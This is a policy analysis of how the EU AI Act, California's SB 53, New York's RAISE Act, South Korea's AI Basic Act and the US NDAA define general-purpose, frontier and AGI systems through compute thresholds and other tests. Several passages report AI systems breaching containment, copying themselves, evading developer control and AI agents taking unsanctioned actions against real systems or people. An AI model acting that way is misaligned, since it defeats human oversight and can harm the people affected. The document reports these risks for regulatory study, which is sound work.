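The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to match recital 98. It is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which by the usual rule of thumb means about 17 trillion tokens. The match is loose, as the Commission's annex of eight unnamed models shows. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters, well above the recital's figure, but falls below the threshold because it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used eleven times as much text. An image model with a billion parameters took about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. It could fall on either side of the threshold, because the Commission allows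 developers' estimates to be wrong by up to 30%.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records that the Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower. The Commission raised it after dropping several reference models that universities and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Excluding them may be good policy, but it has nothing to do with generality, because being trained by academics does not narrow a model's range of abilities.

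The criterion is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission stresses in its *General FAQ* that the criterion is not an absolute rule. In exceptional cases, a model may meet it and still fall outside the definition, or miss it and still fall inside. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train therefore has a good argument that the model falls outside the definition, but cannot be certain of it.

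The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's overview, does not list the definition among the main changes. It also lists no guidelines on this subject after those of July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from another law firm, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines. This looks like a mistake, since the European Commission dates them to 18 July 2025 and Mayer Brown describes the same threshold of 10^23. The AI Office has since added a set of questions and answers on how it interprets the definitions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. These discussions may well settle borderline cases before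 any reach a court.

### Which models pass and fail

The European Commission illustrates its test with ten imaginary models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad text from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, limited range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
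| Speech from text | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Raising image resolution | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Repairing damaged images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with some poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

Nine of the ten are not general-purpose AI models, provided that they can do only the narrow tasks described, and the criterion misclassifies six of those nine. This isn't an error rate for real models, because the Commission presumably chose awkward cases on purpose, but it shows how little the criterion settles on its own. A transcription model produces text, as a chatbot does, and may have taken as much compute to train. It differs from a chatbot because transcription is a narrow task, so the Commission has to go back to the phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks",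 which the criterion was supposed to make easier to apply.

Two of the examples do not fit the Commission's wording. The criterion mentions models that turn text into images, but a model that sharpens a blurry photograph turns one image into another. On a literal reading, it fails the output part of the criterion, yet the Commission says it passes. The result is the same either way, but the mismatch could reasonably confuse a developer of image software.

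Chess and weather models fail the criterion because of what they produce, so a weather model trained with 10^27 FLOP would fail just as one trained with 10^24 would. ESM3, a protein model that some would like to bring under the systemic-risk rules, also fails because protein sequences are neither language in the Commission's sense nor images. Anyone who wants to include it has to rely on the exception for models that miss the criterion but are still broad.

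In earlier questions and answers, the European Commission explained that a model can still be general-purpose if its developer has made it particularly good at one task. For example, a chatbot with extra training on contracts can still write poems and explain photosynthesis. The transcription model is different because it never had such other abilities.

The Commission gives no example of the opposite case, a small model that qualifies because it is broad. The 3.8-billion-parameter language model in its annex seems the natural candidate, since it falls below the compute threshold but has nearly four times the parameters that recital 98 mentions. Such cases may become more common through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In Burden and colleagues' scores, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters beat a model with 405 billion. DLA Piper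 told clients that the larger model's compute counts towards the distilled model's total, but this appears to be wrong, because the Commission's annex lists the larger model's training among the things that developers need not count. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's breadth without the larger model's compute being added to its total.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

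Companies often adapt other companies' models, and recital 97 recognises that this can produce new models. The Act doesn't specify how much a model must change to count as new. The European Commission considers that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

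If a model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, another company could use up to a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, to adapt it without exceeding the limit. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. (For models with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP.) In this example, the substitute limit is about seven times lower than the one based on the original figure.

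The rule is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, companies that adapt large models would reach it with much less data than companies that adapt small ones. A company that exceeds the relative limit has fairly light duties if the model is an ordinary one, because its documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification.

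The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider could double the compute in a later round of training without creating a new model in law. It would have to keep the documentation up to date, but its duties would not start again from the beginning.

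Compute seems an even weaker proxy here than it is for generality. DLA Piper reports seeing small amounts of additional training quickly change what a model can do, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls mainly forward-looking. It bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that this much compute will significantly change a model, and cites no experiments.

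Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that there is an objective dividing line between a modified model and a new one. They compare the question to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. They would compare the two versions' behaviour, either by testing both or by using a proxy such as compute, once experiments have shown that the proxy predicts changes in behaviour. They also note that a modification can make a model less general. A company that spent half the original compute turning a chatbot into a pure transcription tool would pass the one-third mark, but the result might no longer be a general-purpose AI model.

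### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have tied binding duties to a definition like this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It uses "middle powers" to mean places that host no developer of frontier models but still have influence as markets or rule-makers.

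Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts in each jurisdiction for provisions on systemic-risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. They recorded an area as having no provisions only after completing the search, and had outside experts check the results. They counted a document as defining general-purpose AI only if it defined the class itself or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI. They excluded defence, court rulings and most voluntary commitments by companies.

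Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where, as Schwab and colleagues point out, precision matters least.

These jurisdictions may not need a precise definition of a general-purpose AI model. Schwab and colleagues found that duties there usually fall on businesses that use AI, on online platforms or on firms that a regulator already supervises. A bank regulator that requires banks to report serious AI failures, for example, needs to define "bank" and "failure", but not generality. A law needs that definition when it places duties on whoever builds the model. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers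 to evaluate their models.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read. They left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

### How far the definition is from AGI

A general-purpose AI model can lack most of what researchers expect of AGI. It could be worse than the median adult at every task it performs, as long as its work still counts as competent. It does not need long-term memory, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. It does not need to learn new skills after training, which Morris and colleagues require for Competent AGI and which is central to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It does not need sight or hearing either, since text alone is enough.

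Image generators show most clearly how far a general-purpose AI model can be from AGI. A model that generates images from text may be unable to hold a conversation, add up a bill or remember anything, and would score close to zero in most of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The European Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

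An AGI might not fall within the EU's much larger class of general-purpose AI models. Most definitions of AGI describe systems, and a system could in principle reach human level by combining many specialised models, none of which is general-purpose by itself. Classification also depends on whether a model has been placed on the market. If a company built a model that met every definition of AGI and used it only for its own research, the model would probably not be a "general-purpose AI model" under Article 3(63) until the company began to offer it to customers or rely on it to serve them.

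## Systemic-risk and frontier models: laws that measure scale

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, questions and answers from March 2025, a company normally places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use can be exempt, but not if the model is one "with systemic risk". A company that used a human-level model for everyday work in its European offices, and never sold access to it, could therefore still have duties under the Act if the model belonged to this class. A model's classification depends on how it compares with other models and, in practice, mostly on how much computation went into training it.

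### A class defined by the best models

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model. For example, if users can bypass a model's safeguards and get instructions for making a nerve agent, every app built on that model may have the same flaw.

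Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and sets no fixed level of ability. Some model is always the most advanced, so even GPT-3 would have met the definition in 2020.

The opposite case matters more for AGI. Several companies might reach human level, and one of them might then go far beyond it. The human-level models would no longer match the most advanced model, so they would cease to have high-impact capabilities even though they had not changed. The Commission could still regulate them by other routes, but the definition sets no fixed level of capability above which a model always qualifies.

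The European Commission accepts that the set of models classed as posing systemic risk will change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to capable models. It reasons that the most advanced models may bring new risks. That makes sense for a risk like convincing fake video, which people can learn to distrust, but less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer once a better model comes out.

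### How the EU classifies a model

Classification under Articles 51 and 52 goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider works out whether it has a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63). If not, the systemic-risk rules do not apply, however much compute the provider used.
2. The provider adds up the training compute. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
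3. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
4. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model does not belong in the class.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

Under recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, the total in step 2 includes the main training run and other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10^24 on this other work, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would put the model over the threshold.

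The presumption is rebuttable, but the provider has to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission does not have to test the model before the duties apply. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission explains that a provider may argue that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models and does not pose the associated risks. Because the standard is relative, this argument gets easier to make as a model ages. For example, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be far behind two years later.

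The European Commission also allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons", but gives no examples. A provider might concede that its model is among the best but argue that its safeguards make it safe. That argument should fail, because providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risk. If a promise of good safeguards were enough to exempt a model, the most confident companies would escape supervision.

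Contesting the presumption does not suspend the duties, so a cautious provider would comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission decides on 1 September. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the provider has had the duties since 1 March. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

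The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
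- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it has
- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
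- the number of registered end users

The Act comes closest to describing AGI in Annex XIII's criterion on benchmarks and evaluations, which covers breadth, learning and autonomy. Researchers' definitions of AGI include these features too. But Annex XIII doesn't set human performance as a standard, assign weights to its criteria or set pass marks, so the Commission has to make an overall judgement.

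The mention of biological sequences suggests that the legislators were thinking of protein models like ESM3, although ESM3 would still have to count as general-purpose to be covered.

A model's reach has nothing to do with whether it is AGI. A mediocre chatbot that nobody would call human-level could have a large impact on the market if thousands of businesses installed it, and the Commission could then consider designating it.

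### The risks in recital 110

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, several of which are also standard topics in arguments about AGI. Those arguments vary so much that the right-hand column can only be a rough judgement.

| Risk in recital 110 | Also common in arguments about AGI? |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over models that do not follow human intent | Yes |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Yes |
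| Models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, but AI below human level could also cause this |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes, but AI below human level could also cause this |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Sometimes |
| Harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security | Sometimes |
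| Chain reactions that affect a whole city, community or field of activity | Sometimes |
| Illegal, false or discriminatory content | Rarely |
| Harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy | Rarely |

The overlap is clearest in the first two rows. People in the AGI debate worried about machines escaping control, copying themselves and building their successors long before the EU had an AI law. But the legislators did not make any of these risks depend on human-level ability. A model could copy itself to another server even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as tax law.

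Loss of control is already part of the EU's enforcement work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel, whose members took up their posts in June 2026, contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Schwab and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Neither the office nor the institute had to decide first whether a model was AGI.

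Cyber risk illustrates why the legislators linked danger to general ability. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company restricted access to vetted partners. Its skill at hacking seems to have come from broader abilities, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. If dangerous skills often arise this way, a law that regulated only models built for hacking would not cover the models that are best at it.

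### Why the legislators chose compute

In recital 111, the legislators wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". They made a weaker claim about compute, calling it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" only according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and did not say that it predicts generality.

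This gap matters less for generality than it might seem, because the 10^25 FLOP presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a model's breadth should in principle be established first. In practice, the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model also starts with compute, at 10^23 FLOP, so both stages rely heavily on the same measurement.

The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before there is a model to benchmark. They reserve chips and set budgets months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it is complete, as the European Commission points out with reference to recital 112. The legislators also recognised in recital 111 that a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after its release. If the duties began only once somebody had demonstrated a dangerous capability, providers would assess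 the risk after exposing the public to it.

A compute threshold also limits the rules to companies with a lot of money. In March 2025, the European Commission cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost tens of millions of euros, and said only a handful of companies had such models. A university laboratory could be fairly sure, without legal advice, that the systemic-risk rules did not apply to it.

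The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". This describes the aim accurately, but the only number in Article 51 is an amount of compute. The legislators accepted a weaker measure of capability because it can be applied before release. To deal with its mistakes, they made the presumption rebuttable and added designation. That was a reasonable choice in 2024, provided that somebody kept the compute threshold up to date.

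### Has the threshold changed?

As of early December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP, and no proposal to change it appears to have been published. The Commission can change it without a new Act. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

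Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties for general-purpose models applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a fuller procedure.

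In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the systemic-risk criteria had lower priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

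The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July, was another opportunity to change the threshold but seems to have left it unchanged. Its drafters described it as a set of targeted amendments to fix implementation problems, such as late technical standards for high-risk systems.

Article 51(3) names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a new threshold, but the two can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that capability. With more efficient hardware, more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have to rise to cover only the most advanced models.

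Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Raising it fits the text of the Act better, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Somebody who mainly cares whether a model can help to build a weapon should want the threshold kept where it is or lowered. The French and German argument is about cost, which is a legitimate concern but doesn't bear on how a model compares with the most advanced ones or whether it can help to build a weapon. Using outside estimates, Schwab and colleagues put the French company Mistral AI below 10^26 FLOP, so a European threshold at that level would free Mistral from the presumption.

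### California's "generality of output"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Under SB 53, a model counts as a "foundation model" if its training data was broad, if it was "designed for generality of output" and if people can adapt it to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. As in the EU, later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

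The Californian phrase "designed for generality of output" concerns what the developer intended, whereas the EU definition requires that a model "displays" generality. The Californian wording does not require competence, so a model that attempted every task and did all of them badly would seem to satisfy it. A model built for one purpose that turned out to be good at many might not. Few developers would use 10^26 operations on either, so the phrase probably matters only for excluding large specialised models, such as those for weather or proteins. It does not compare the model with humans, and its only resemblance to AGI is the word "generality".

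California adds a revenue test. According to the law firm ZwillGen, some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report covers basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. These disclosures are public, whereas the comparable EU ones go to regulators.

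Revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure what their models can do. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one earns more from an unrelated business, such as advertising. The California Legislature knew that the revenue threshold, like the compute threshold, would leave gaps. The findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

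California also defines risk more narrowly than the EU. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, including a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. This definition excludes bias and disinformation, which recital 110 includes. Both laws cover loss of control, and neither makes it depend on AGI.

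### New York's change of test

New York first wrote a more elaborate definition, then dropped it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

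The original version of New York's AI safety law combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from a larger frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, the legal publisher JD Supra reported. This would have brought in distilled models that used too little compute to meet the 10^26 threshold.

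MultiState reports that the final version follows California on which models the law covers, so the distillation test appears to be gone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, gives the amended definition, which has the same elements as California's: a broad data set, design for "generality of output", adaptability to a range of tasks and more than 10^26 operations. New York also replaced an earlier test based on compute spending with the $500 million revenue test.

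Because both states use the same definition, companies can classify a model once. However, neither state's definition now covers small models that are highly capable.

### South Korea's high-performance AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT, in its notice of the draft decree, classed AI systems as "high-performance" if their cumulative training compute was at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government later said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

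Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a separate draft notice that combines the compute threshold with additional risk-based criteria. Unlike the other three tests, the Korean test does not seem to require generality. A chess program trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall outside the EU and American laws because it does only one thing. In South Korea it would meet the compute threshold, and only the risk criteria would exclude it.

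The Korean rules also apply to AI systems rather than models, which brings them closer to most definitions of AGI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that a system can be both high-performance and "high-impact", a separate class for sensitive uses. The operator of such a system has two sets of duties.

### One model under four laws

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training compute is:

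6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the threshold in the other three places. The example is realistic because the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other main conditions | Does it cover the 3.6 × 10^25 model? |
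|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | General-purpose AI model | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Further risk-based criteria | No |

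In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties also apply to open-source models. The European Commission explains that open-source providers lose their exemption from the documentation duties if their model carries systemic risk. A provider that placed its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

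The provider would have a good case for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk if the model dated from 2024, since the best models are now far more capable. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute that triggers the presumption, yet it fell short of the threshold that Burden and colleagues thought suitable for calling a model general-purpose. Meta could hardly rely on this result, because the Commission's own test requires much less breadth, but it illustrates that compute and measured ability are only loosely related.

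If the developer uses 45 trillion tokens instead, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, above all four thresholds. In California, the developer has to publish a transparency report, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it also needs the safety framework. New York will impose similar transparency duties from January 2027. In South Korea, if the system also meets the risk criteria, its operator has to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and submit the results to the authorities.

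The penalties differ far more than the definitions. Stan reports that the European Commission can fine providers, evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

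## Where governments use the word AGI, and what for

Companies can work out their duties under the EU, Californian, New York and South Korean laws without deciding whether a model is AGI. But the term appears in at least one US statute, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. In Section 1535, Congress ordered the Department of Defense in December 2025 to set up a committee of senior officials to study, among other things, systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section places no duty on any company.

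### Section 1535 and the bill before it

Senator Mike Rounds had proposed such a committee in July 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Much of the bill's wording reappears in the enacted text, which AGORA's online archive of AI laws reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). But Congress changed the committee's name and several of its tasks.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
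| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Technology to forecast | Whatever would support AGI | Whatever could enable AGI |
| Rival countries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| The department's own plans | A strategy for adopting AGI | A strategy for adopting "advanced or general purpose" AI |
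| Funding | Options such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs only |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails for human decisions, and ways to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |

Section 1535 contains "artificial general intelligence" four times and "general purpose artificial intelligence" three times. Congress used the first term for tasks that involve looking ahead or watching rivals, and the second for tasks concerning the Pentagon's own networks and systems. This makes some sense, because the Pentagon can buy general-purpose AI today. But Congress defined neither term, so nobody can be sure how far their meanings differ.

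The omission looks deliberate. S. 2604 defined two terms, AGI and "innovation ecosystem" (a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies). Section 1535 keeps the definition of "innovation ecosystem" word for word but replaces the definition of AGI with a reference to an existing definition of "artificial intelligence".

### The definition that Congress dropped

S. 2604 defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", unlike narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". Each part of this definition raises a problem.

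The word "potential" widens the definition the most. Suppose a language model cannot keep a company's accounts, but probably could with a spreadsheet, a search tool and another month of training. A loose reading of "potential" covers this model and almost every other large language model, while a strict reading covers only finished systems that could do the work today. The loose reading suits a committee that is supposed to examine systems before they reach human level, but it would be hard to defend in a rule for companies, which would have to report what their products might become.

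The phrase "human intelligence" does not specify which people a system should be compared with. A system that knows more about drug interactions than a typical adult but less than a pharmacist matches human intelligence at that task if it is compared with the typical adult, but not if it is compared with the pharmacist. Using the phrase also means comparing a system's results with a general quality of people, when the natural comparison is with people's results on the same tasks.

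"Most" has the same gap as Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels, since there is no list of tasks to count.

The contrast with narrow systems adds little, because a chess engine could never match people across most cognitive tasks anyway. It does limit "potential" slightly, by blocking the argument that a chess engine might become general. However, "designed for" has the same weakness as California's "designed for generality of output". If a system built only to write software turned out to be good at law and accounting too, its developer could still call it narrow. The contrast may also mislead readers into thinking that every system is either narrow or AGI, when a chatbot that does many things at a mediocre level is neither.

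### Why Congress could leave the word undefined

The rules against vague laws mainly protect people who have to obey those laws. Section 1535 gives orders only to officials, who can ask Congress what it meant. If they misunderstand, the likely result is a report on the wrong subject, and nobody is fined. The committee has to meet every quarter and report by 31 January 2027 whether or not AGI arrives. Because its remit covers advanced AI in general, it can also study a system without deciding whether the system is AGI.

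If Congress had instead required developers of "artificial general intelligence" to notify the Secretary within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to decide in September 2026 whether GPT-6 Astra counted, even though published definitions differed. A company could have broken the law by picking the wrong definition, and a court might well have found the provision too vague to enforce.

Another part of the same act, Section 1513, does lead to obligations for companies. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it orders security standards for AI technologies that the department adopts, and these will become requirements in procurement contracts. A supplier can tell from its contract whether the standards apply.

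Leaving AGI undefined still has a drawback. If the committee reports that China is five years away from AGI, Congress will not know what to expect in five years unless the committee adds a definition. Journalists have already had to find a definition elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed a description from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". That is much stricter than the "most" in Rounds's bill, so the article's readers would imagine a more distant technology than he had described.

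The deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that it has met. In a March letter published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks asked the department for a briefing on its plans within 60 days. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence of inactivity, because Section 1535 does not require the department to announce meetings, and it requires publication of only the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

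### Proposals for the next defence act

Some lawmakers want to go further in the act for fiscal 2027. With Honor (2026), a group that supports military veterans in politics, listed two proposals on AGI among its initial submissions for the Senate's version. One would require the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to include an assessment of progress towards AGI. The other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

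Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a far more detailed plan in June, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run war games, monitor rivals and plan the government's response to an AI emergency. The department would also assess whether to build AGI itself in a secure, centralised project.

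Harrigan's definition covers systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. It avoids two weaknesses of S. 2604 by omitting the word "potential" and specifying experts as the human comparator. That comparator works for chemistry and hacking, which have human experts, but it is unclear who would be the human expert in "model autonomy".

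The list also makes Harrigan's "AGI" closer to the EU's idea of systemic risk than to the research definitions. Most of its domains are dangerous, and it omits everyday abilities such as translation, teaching and bookkeeping. The word "including" allows other domains to count, but anyone applying the definition would naturally start with those listed. An AI that excelled at weapons science, hacking and persuasion but could not teach a child to read might therefore qualify as AGI.

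Harrigan would also require the department to write its own definitions of "tiers" of AGI, to guide intelligence collection and procurement. This is sensible, because an intelligence officer ordered to track China's progress towards AGI needs to know what to look for, even if no company's duties depend on the definitions.

It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list the initiative among the bill's technology provisions. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier.

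### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its recommendations. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, as quoted in The Washington Times (2024).

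According to MeriTalk, the commission wrote that AGI is "generally defined" as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled good professionals in every field would meet only the first condition, and most researchers would call a system that met the second superintelligence. The definition is also not a general one, since OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's Competent AGI both require less.

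The confusion between the two conditions has no legal effect while the text is only a recommendation. It would matter if Congress funded the programme, because its managers would need to know when they had succeeded. Under the first condition, they could declare success with a machine that did every desk job as well as a competent employee. The second would require them to keep spending, perhaps for years, on a far more powerful and probably more dangerous machine.

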